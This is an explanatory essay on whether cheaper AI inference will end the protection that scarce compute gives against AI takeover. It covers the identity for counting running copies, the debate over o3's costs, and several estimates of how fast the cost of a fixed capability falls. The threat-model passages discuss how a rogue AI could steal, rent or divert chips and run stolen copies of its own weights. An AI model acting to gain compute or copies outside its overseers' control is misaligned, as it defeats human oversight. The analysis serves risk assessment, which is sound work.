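# Will cheaper inference end the protection that scarce computing power gives against AI takeover?

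## What is the argument from scarce compute?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, pursuing their own aims outside anyone's control, gain power over human society. In one of several routes described by writers on AI risk, a very large population of AI systems, each about as able as a skilled person, outmanoeuvres its human opponents by thinking faster and coordinating better. The argument from scarce compute is an objection to this scenario. AI systems need computing power (compute) to run, and the supply is finite. If a dangerous AI needs a lot of compute, only a few instances of it can run at once, and they may be too weak to overpower humans.

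The objection weakens as computing gets cheaper. How much protection scarcity gives, and for how long, depends on how much compute exists in the world, how much of it a hostile AI could use, and how much each running instance needs, all of which people can at least estimate.

### Why a running copy occupies hardware

AI developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using very large quantities of data. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, a 2026 interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Each use takes compute, so the total grows roughly in proportion to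 use. Heim estimates that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily need close to 100 times the compute.

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. The expense comes from keeping the copy running, since duplicating the model's file costs almost nothing.

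Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains where that expense comes from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes of the chips' memory. When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole input together and store intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. Then they generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read from memory both the parameters and the request's cache, which takes up a little under 300 megabytes when the text is about 8,500 tokens long.

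A single read of the parameters serves every request on the rack at that moment, but each request needs its own cache and arithmetic. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, total output rises as users join until there are about 870 on the rack, or twelve per chip. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully used, and each further user slows the rest. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, more typical of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), that point comes at 130 users, fewer than two per chip. So each copy takes up some of the hardware, and the more text it has to keep in memory, the more it takes up.

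A count of AI copies means little without their speed, because an operator can often fit in more copies by running each one more slowly. A steadier measure is the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent as one continuously running session. Because it works nights and weekends, they count its weekly hours as equal to those of about four full-time employees. They point out that hours are only part of the conversion, because agents can also work much faster than people and the quality of the work varies.

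Chips also differ, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

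Raw computing power is only a rough measure of how many copies of a model can run, because the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than its arithmetic speed when a model generates text. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than raw operations per second. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6.

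### The case for protection

The first AI system able to plan and carry out a takeover may be expensive to run. *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?*, a forum comment that predates the current debate, illustrates this with invented numbers. It describes a human-level AI that needs 250 servers, each with 16 chips at $25,000 apiece. This $100 million of hardware does the cognitive work of ten people in the top 0.1% of intelligence. At $10 million per person, the system barely competes with human staff. Somebody would have to spend very large sums on expanding chip production before the system could matter much, and the comment calls this interval a "warning" period. However, it makes an exception for a malicious system, which is the case at issue here.

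The argument gained substance when developers began using inference as well as training to make their models more capable. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and do better the more they write. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains how this could limit the number of copies a company can run. A company that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the resulting number of copies in the millions. But if the company makes its next gains by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also concludes that each copy would need more compute, so fewer could run at once.

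Ord also argues that if the first human-level systems cost less than human labour, their owner can deploy them at a profit and spend the profit on renting chips to run more of them. If they cost more, this cycle does not start, and researchers may have time to study the systems and show them to political leaders before they transform society. High running costs also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, since the thief still has to pay for inference.

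The argument applies even if each copy of the AI matches the best human experts. A few hundred such copies would still depend on chips in buildings that other people own and can switch off, and they would face a civilisation of billions with its own experts, armies and industry. While copies are that scarce, a takeover attempt would fail, and an AI able to plan one would probably realise this. The argument is weaker for an AI far beyond human ability, because a handful of copies might be enough.

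### The exchange over o3

The best-known version of the argument is Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), published a few weeks after OpenAI announced o3. At its most expensive setting, o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes these puzzles as very simple for humans, but they had been beyond earlier language models. Kidd compared the cost with a scenario of Holden Karnofsky's, in which the compute used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Kidd wrote that this scenario seemed "much less plausible" if the first such systems were as expensive as o3. He expected frontier models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, so he worried less about AI that wins by numbers or speed,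 and slightly more about AI that wins by being cleverer than any human.

The $3,000 estimate was probably too low. Ord (2025) noticed in April that the published estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 a puzzle to $200, and inferred that the estimate for the expensive setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. Even at $3,000, one puzzle would have used about 1,500 H100-hours if all the money went on renting chips at about $2 per H100-hour, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2024 prices. At that rate, OpenAI's entire fleet of chips at the end of 2025 would have finished about 1,200 puzzles an hour.

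Readers who replied to Kidd mostly accepted that o3 was expensive but questioned the conclusions drawn from that. One pointed out that a leading lab could switch its compute from development to inference and still run a large number of very fast AIs. On this view, high costs restrain a terrorist group or an escaped AI, but not the labs and governments that this reader worried about most. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers can use an expensive model to make a cheap one. They can collect the correct solutions that the model finds by long search and train a successor to produce them directly, so that running costs fall from 1,000 times the old level to 100 times, then ten, and eventually below where they began. Another reader observed that o3 had written several novels' worth of text to solve simple puzzles, where a person thinking aloud would need less than a thousandth as much,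 and took this as a sign that much waste could still be removed. A conceptual objection was that running many copies in parallel is itself a way of spending more inference on a problem, so the contrast between a crowd of ordinary workers and a few slow geniuses may be less sharp than it seems.

### Counting copies

A single identity ties these points together:

**copies = (total compute × share available) ÷ compute per copy**

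Total compute is the working stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes three months. The share available depends on who is running the copies. OpenAI used 10–15% of the operating total, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A rogue AI, one pursuing its own aims outside the control of any person or organisation, would have only the share it could steal, rent or divert from its developer.

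The o3 exchange was about compute per copy, which can vary enormously. For example, 10% of 16 million H100-equivalents is 1.6 million, which is enough to run 16,000 copies if each needs 100 H100-equivalents, or 16 million copies if each needs a tenth of one.

The number of AI copies that can run equals total compute, times the share available to them, divided by the compute each copy needs. If the stock of chips triples in a year while compute per copy falls to a tenth, the same share can run thirty times as many copies.

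A copy can become cheaper to run for different reasons. Better models and software (algorithmic efficiency) reduce the compute each copy needs. Cheaper chips don't change that requirement, but they let the same budget buy more compute, which adds to the total supply. A seller who accepts a thinner profit margin lowers the price without changing either quantity. Treating the whole fall in price as a reduction in compute per copy, and then also multiplying by the growth in chips, counts part of the gain twice.

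The threshold count is the number of copies at which an AI takeover attempt would become credible. The protection period is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and the point when that many copies can run.

Some writers think there will be no such period. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) argues that hardware for many copies will already exist when the software arrives, because training a language model takes several orders of magnitude more compute than running one instance of it. Someone made the same objection to the forum comment about inference silicon, citing a model of AI progress in which, by default, training an AI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for one human working year. Ord's essay and Kidd's post in effect give reasons to expect a smaller ratio.

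### Prevention, delay and slowing

People who appeal to scarce compute may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that scarcity prevents takeover because the number of AI copies never reaches the threshold. This requires a lasting limit on either the supply of chips or how cheap a dangerous copy can become. A weaker claim is that scarcity delays takeover by the length of the protection period. The forum comment's warning period and Ord's initial period of study are both such delays. The third claim is that scarcity slows a takeover once it has begun, since a rogue AI with few copies must acquire more chips to gain more copies, and chips are slow to make. Heim says that if AI had 100 times as many users tomorrow, there would not be enough compute to serve them, and the factories and gas turbines needed for more could not be built quickly.

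Evidence against one claim may not undermine the others. A steady fall in the compute needed per copy weakens the claim that scarcity prevents takeover, because the number of copies would eventually pass any fixed threshold, but scarcity could still delay takeover by several years. Whether scarcity slows a takeover depends on how much hardware a rogue AI could seize or rent within weeks or months, and annual price trends have little bearing on that.

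The main reply to the scarcity argument is that the first dangerous system may be very expensive but will not stay so, and scarcity therefore only delays the danger. The cost of a fixed level of performance, such as a given benchmark score, falls several-fold each year while the stock of chips grows. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Kidd's own post puts the excess cost of deployment at about 1,000 times and the fall in inference costs at about ten times a year. At that rate, by a rough calculation, the excess would be gone in three years, even without new chips. The reply succeeds only if costs fall this way for the dangerous capability itself, growing demand from other users does not absorb the savings, and the threshold count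 is near enough to the starting count for a few years of growth to close the gap.

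## How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall?

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply since companies began selling access to language models. Published estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, where a tenfold fall means that work costing $100 now will cost $10 in a year. The difference matters a great deal to the argument from scarce compute. An AI that costs a thousand times too much to run in large numbers will stay too expensive for about a decade if prices halve each year, but will become affordable in about a year if they fall 900-fold annually.

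### Measuring the decline

Researchers usually hold capability fixed by choosing a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They go through models in order of release and keep a model only if it reaches the chosen score more cheaply than every earlier model that reached it. This gives a list of record low prices with their dates. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices:

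**ln P(t) = a − b × t**

Here P is the price, t is the time in years, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the price falls by the same factor every year. That factor is e^b, so b = 2.3 means the price falls about tenfold a year, and b = 3.7 means it falls about 40-fold.

In March 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give, and cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. The lowest price for that score then fell to $15 (GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023), $6 (Mistral Large, February 2024), $0.50 (Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024), $0.13 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024) and $0.12 (Phi 4, December 2024).

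Between the first and last data points, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI published a rate of 40-fold a year, which is the slope of a line fitted to the prices. The line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Both calculations are reasonable, but with only six prices, the second gives a rate about 50% higher.

### Following the cheapest model

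Epoch AI repeated the exercise for several scores on each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI left out prices from before January 2024, the median rose to 200. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines would persist, since they had all happened within the previous year.

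In a November 2024 article, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) estimated that the cost of a fixed capability was falling tenfold a year. Later studies with far more data have superseded this estimate, but it lies near the middle of their findings.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, using archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest dataset, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, has 21 prices for 19 models. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how cost changed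 over time with the score held constant.

Costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9) and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as 5 to 10 times a year. Their SWE-bench estimate is based on 13 prices and has an interval of 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with either rising costs or a very fast fall. When they included every model in the sample, even those that were poor value, the three rates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

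In 2025, Erol and colleagues proposed a different measure, the cost of pass, which is the expected spending to get one correct answer. It equals the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Gundlach and colleagues quote their results as a fall by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 3.23 a year on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. These rates differ by a factor of nearly eight, even though the method and the subject were the same.

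The newest large estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is that the cost of a fixed capability has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or about 47% a quarter. The report, written for Epoch AI, uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It counts the full cost of completing a task and considers different settings of each model as well as different models. The settings matter because the cheapest way to reach a modest score is sometimes a strong model set to reason only briefly.

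*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with one of OpenAI's reasoning models from January 2025, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna could get roughly the same score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question, a fall of about 725 times in under 18 months. That is more than 80 times a year, much faster than the average rate the example is used to illustrate.

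### Following the whole market

Some economists instead estimate how price depends on capability across all the models on sale, then track how the price of the same capability changes from month to month. The resulting measure, called a hedonic index, shows a much slower fall in price.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). All of that decline took place in 2025. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. However, the task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest models and depend on token counts from a single date, so Zhu concludes that they cannot test the figure of a 13-fold fall per year.

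The result is low partly because Zhu's index gives a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, the price at constant capability fell by about 7 times a year when each model counted equally and by about 21 times when Zhu weighted the models by use. Equal weighting does not fully explain the low result, because Zhu also followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI does, and found falls of only 1.6 and 2.3 times a year for two levels. Neither level was new, since half the models in the sample had already passed the lower one in January 2025 and a quarter had passed the higher one. These prices are also per token, so they leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task.

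*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) is a useful check because its index starts earlier and weights models by the tokens people buy. It puts the fall at 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4, between February 2024 and October 2026. Like Zhu, it attributes the decline almost entirely to new models, since sellers rarely change the prices of existing ones.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 60 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and estimated how long the typical price in each took to halve. It took 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range models, equivalent to prices falling by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The fitted trends for these two tiers were weak, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation in prices. The trend for flagship models explained only 3%, too little to give a useful halving time.

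These half-lives are a poor measure of how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, because Du defined the tiers by price. An economy model costs less than 50 cents per million input tokens, whatever it can do, and a mid-range model that becomes cheap enough moves into the economy tier. The economy models of 2026 are also far more capable than those of 2023. Du measured something closer to how much customers pay for a typical cheap model, which can stay fairly steady while such models improve.

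### New models in late 2026

Recent releases suggest that the decline has continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as the developer Simon Willison noted. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that the model nearly matches Astra in coding, computer use and professional work.

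Outside measurements mostly support this. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines models' results on a set of benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scores one point below Astra on the index and costs $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra.

This pair is a poor guide to the trend, because a 4.5-fold fall every 26 days would compound to more than a billion-fold in a year. Much of the gap also reflects how expensive the last few points are at any one time. GPT-6 Sol, released a week before GPT-6.1 Sol, scored five points below Astra and cost only $1.05 per task. Comparing successive versions of the same product is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, cost $1.99 per task. Less than three months later, GPT-6.1 Sol cost 64% less and scored five points higher.

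In a second comparison, OpenAI reports that Luna, the smallest of its GPT-5.6 models, outperformed Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task almost 99% lower, a nearly 100-fold difference. OpenAI chose both the test and the competitor, and the comparison would probably favour Luna less on a test where Fable 5 did better. Even so, the cheaper Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol came out as Zhu's data ended or soon after, and they are evidence against treating the flat first half of 2026 as the end of the decline.

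### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of the cheapest model at a set score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of one correct answer | Published 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
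| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a set score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price at constant quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 times |
| Zhu | List price at constant capability, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Du | Typical price within a price tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 and 1.9 times |

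A price per token is misleading when newer models write more tokens to reach the same answer. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study because they do this. It also compared its token prices with the full cost of running the tests and found similar declines, though where the two differed most, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost per test only 200-fold.

List prices can also understate how fast costs fall. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list prices for input and output as GPT-6 Sol and writes 10–30% more output, yet Artificial Analysis found that it costs 31% less per task. One visible change is that OpenAI raised its discount for input that a model has already processed from 90% to 95%, which lowers costs for agents that reread the same material many times. Cost per completed task is a better guide than list price to how much work a population of AI copies could complete.

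Costs fall fastest for performance that AI has only just reached. Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and found that the cost of reaching the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. The first model to achieve a score is often large and inefficient, so later models can match it much more cheaply. After a few years, a small model can achieve the same score, and there is less left to save.

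The GPT-4 example follows this pattern. Its record low price fell by a factor of almost 290 in the first 14 months, from $37.50 to 13 cents, and then by one cent in the next seven months. A single annual rate hides this slowdown. Because of the slowdown, a study of long-established scores will also find a slower decline than a study of new ones, even if both use the same method.

A dangerous capability would be new at first, so the faster early rates seem more relevant to it than the slow later ones. But the early rates partly reflect a selection effect. Each series begins with the first model to reach a given score, and that model tends to be unusually expensive for what it does, so part of the early fall is a return to a normal price.

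Epoch AI's rate of 900 times a year matches the slope of a line through its prices for reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. The line passes through four models released over seven months in 2024, during which the lowest price fell about 60 times, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Prices would have fallen 900 times in a year only if they had kept falling at the same pace for another five months, and there is no particular reason to think they would have. The slowest rate, 9 times a year, matches the prices for reaching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test and is based on six models over 18 months.

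New models also arrive at irregular intervals, so the result depends on which releases the period includes. Two months out of eighteen account for half of the decline in Zhu's main index. Starting one month later lowers the measured decline from about 40% a year to 35%.

Prices depend partly on profit margins, which sellers can change without changing the model. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, three weeks after launching it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the company credited efficiency gains, and adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had been pressuring it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the cut came from each. A researcher who recorded Luna's price before the cut would have found it about five times as high as one who recorded it a few weeks later.

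Gundlach and colleagues tried to limit this problem by analyzing open-weight models separately. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open models and 5.3 for the full set. The gap was much larger on competition mathematics, 4.7 against 11.7, which suggests that shrinking profit margins contributed to the faster decline. However, the intervals overlap, so the difference could also be chance. Epoch AI had looked for shrinking margins in its earlier data and found no clear evidence of them.

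A small model trained on leaked test questions, or on very similar ones, can match a large model's score without matching its ability. The price of reaching a given score then falls faster than the price of the capability. Epoch AI warned of this in 2025 and thought the practice had become more common since 2024.

Zhu's study contains the best evidence of how much this might matter. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check, six showed a pattern consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated distances between them. In two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated annual fall shrank by more than half on a logarithmic scale, for example from 2.1 times a year to 1.4. Nobody has applied the same test to Roodman's estimate. If tuning had doubled the logarithm of that estimate,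 the true figure would be about 3.6 times a year instead of 13.

### What the rates mean for one expensive task

Suppose an AI can do a task today for $3,000, the early estimate of what o3 cost per ARC-AGI puzzle at its most expensive setting. The table shows how the price would change at three constant rates.

| Fall per year | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
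| 3 times | $3,000 | $1,000 | $333 | $111 |
| 10 times | $3,000 | $300 | $30 | $3 |
| 40 times | $3,000 | $75 | $1.88 | $0.05 |

If a person would charge $300 for the same task, the AI becomes cheaper after about seven and a half months at the fastest rate, one year at the middle rate and a little over two years at the slowest. After three years, the price at the slowest rate is more than 2,000 times the price at the fastest. Small disagreements about the annual rate therefore become very large disagreements about price over the periods that matter here.

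### A range to work with

The most reasonable central estimate is that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with 3 as a low case and 40 as a high case. This estimate lies between the two most relevant ones, a factor of 5 to 10 from Gundlach and colleagues and 13 from Roodman. Both measure the cost of the whole task and track the best-value models on the market. A rogue AI, or anyone else trying to run as many capable copies as possible, would also look for the cheapest way to get the work done, regardless of the average market price.

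The low case assumes that costs fall by a factor of 3 a year. That is close to the factor of 3.4 in the usage-weighted index, and to what would remain of Roodman's figure after a large correction for models tuned to benchmarks. Zhu's estimate is lower, at 1.7 a year. It is a serious estimate of how list prices per token have moved, but Zhu says it cannot establish how the cost of tasks has changed. If the cost of tasks did fall that slowly, a hundredfold reduction would take about nine years, compared with a little over four in the low case.

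The high case is the rate at which the price of GPT-4's science score fell, which is not far above the 31 times that Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest scores. This rate could well apply for a year or so after a new capability appears. For it to last several years, each successor model would have to remove as much waste as the one before, and the GPT-4 series stopped doing so after 14 months. The rates in the hundreds come from periods too short to justify using them.

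All three figures describe prices, so they overstate how fast the compute needed per copy falls. They also apply to a capability only after some model has reached it, and each year's best models have tended to cost more to run than the previous year's. Most of the evidence concerns exam questions and puzzles with definite answers, but a takeover would depend on long, open-ended work by agents. The evidence on that kind of work is limited to a few months of measurements and one estimate, which does not rule out rising costs.

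## What drives the fall in cost, and can it last?

The price of having an AI do a task is the product of four numbers:

**price per task = tokens used × chip time per token × cost of chip time × seller's markup**

Chip time here means hours on a standard chip such as the H100. The central estimate of a tenfold annual fall in price reflects changes in all four numbers, but only the first two affect how much work a given stock of chips can do.

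### Five ways to make a copy cheaper

Newer chips do more arithmetic and move more data per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. A copy that needed one H100-equivalent still needs one, but the operator pays less for it.

Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chips. Operators can store each parameter in fewer bits (quantization), so the chips read less data from memory for each token. They can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them in one pass (speculative decoding). Other techniques shrink the cache that each request needs, so a rack can run more copies of the model at once.

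Developers can also match the performance of an old large model with a new small one. In an early forum post on their work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues describe the number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token, as the most important factor in the price of running it. Both the arithmetic and the memory reads grow in proportion to that number. Developers can reduce it by distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, or by building a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its many parts for each token.

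Shorter reasoning reduces the chip time each task needs. A model that learns to reach an answer in 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000 needs roughly a quarter as much. The number of copies that fit on the hardware may not change much, but each copy finishes about four times as many tasks, so the same chips do the work of four times as many human-equivalent workers.

Competition between sellers lowers the markup. Suppose a company charges $10 for output that costs it $4 to produce, and a rival forces the price down to $5. The price halves, but the company's chips run only as many copies of the model as before. A rogue AI running a stolen copy of its own parameters doesn't pay the markup, so it gains nothing from the cut.

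### Separating efficiency from price

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate algorithmic efficiency from hardware prices and competition. They took the best-value open-weight models, whose prices should be close to cost, and divided the annual fall in price by the annual fall in hardware costs. This left a factor of 3.2 a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on competition mathematics. They round both to 3.

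| Part of the annual fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Extra fall when closed models are included | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Whole fall (product of the three) | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The extra fall in the third row roughly measures how much markups shrank. On mathematics, it accounts for more than a third of the total decline on a logarithmic scale.

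The estimate of 3 is uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 on science and 1.4 to 7.9 on mathematics. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the science figure dropped to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. The best-value figure is the relevant one for anyone trying to run as many copies as possible, but it describes a minority of releases. The hardware adjustment is also slightly ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 30% as a fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. If it is instead a rise in performance per dollar, the factor is 1.3 and the estimate becomes about 3.5.

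They cite as support a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8 times a year, which is evidence for a slower rate.

In the earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues instead compared mid-2025 prices for models of different ages, so that every model was running on current hardware. Across all open-weight models in the middle range of a general knowledge test, the price at constant quality fell by a factor of 3 to 4 for each year of release date. Among record-low prices only, it fell by a factor of 7 to 28, with an average of about 12. A reader questioned whether the lowest price equals the cost of running a model, and the reply conceded that many providers also consider speed when setting prices.

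The thousandfold excess cost that Kidd attributed to o3-like systems disappears in a little over six years if compute per copy falls threefold a year, or in three years if it falls tenfold. Growth in the number of chips would shorten both periods.

### Do gains in training carry over?

Many of the best-known figures for algorithmic progress concern training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. We can use that rate to estimate how quickly other developers will be able to build a dangerous model, but it is less useful for estimating how many copies they could run.

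A rule of thumb connects training efficiency to the cost of inference. When developers split a training budget sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, and the compute needed for each token grows in proportion to the parameters. If a sixfold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to six times as much compute, a model of the same ability can be smaller by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, which is not far below the factor of 3 found from prices. Developers can do better than the rule by training a small model for longer than would minimize the training cost, because the model is then cheaper to run each time it is used.

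In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to inference. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. The highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, equivalent to an 11-fold gain a year. Like the 12-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues, this figure reflects only the models that set records. It also leaves out the number of tokens a model needs, and tuning models to benchmarks would inflate it.

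*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, argues that people wrongly treat the training and inference figures as confirming one another. It estimates that, apart from the switch to the transformer design that language models now use, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient in total, or about 30% a year. It accepts the threefold annual gain in inference but attributes most of it to distillation, in which small models learn from larger ones and so improve as the largest models do. The essay's author says they have no experience training language models, so its numbers are best read as informed guesses.

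Experiments support the emphasis on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. Better data should help inference too, because it makes a model of a given size more capable.

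These experiments were small, with at most 10^19 operations per model, and some improvements have little effect at that size. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented figures in which a mixture of experts saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Small experiments can therefore understate progress at the frontier, and part of the measured progress depends on training runs continuing to grow.

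### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published data that may show training gains speeding up. The data concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers usually measure success by the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token.

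OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

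METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but would take one year at the new rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

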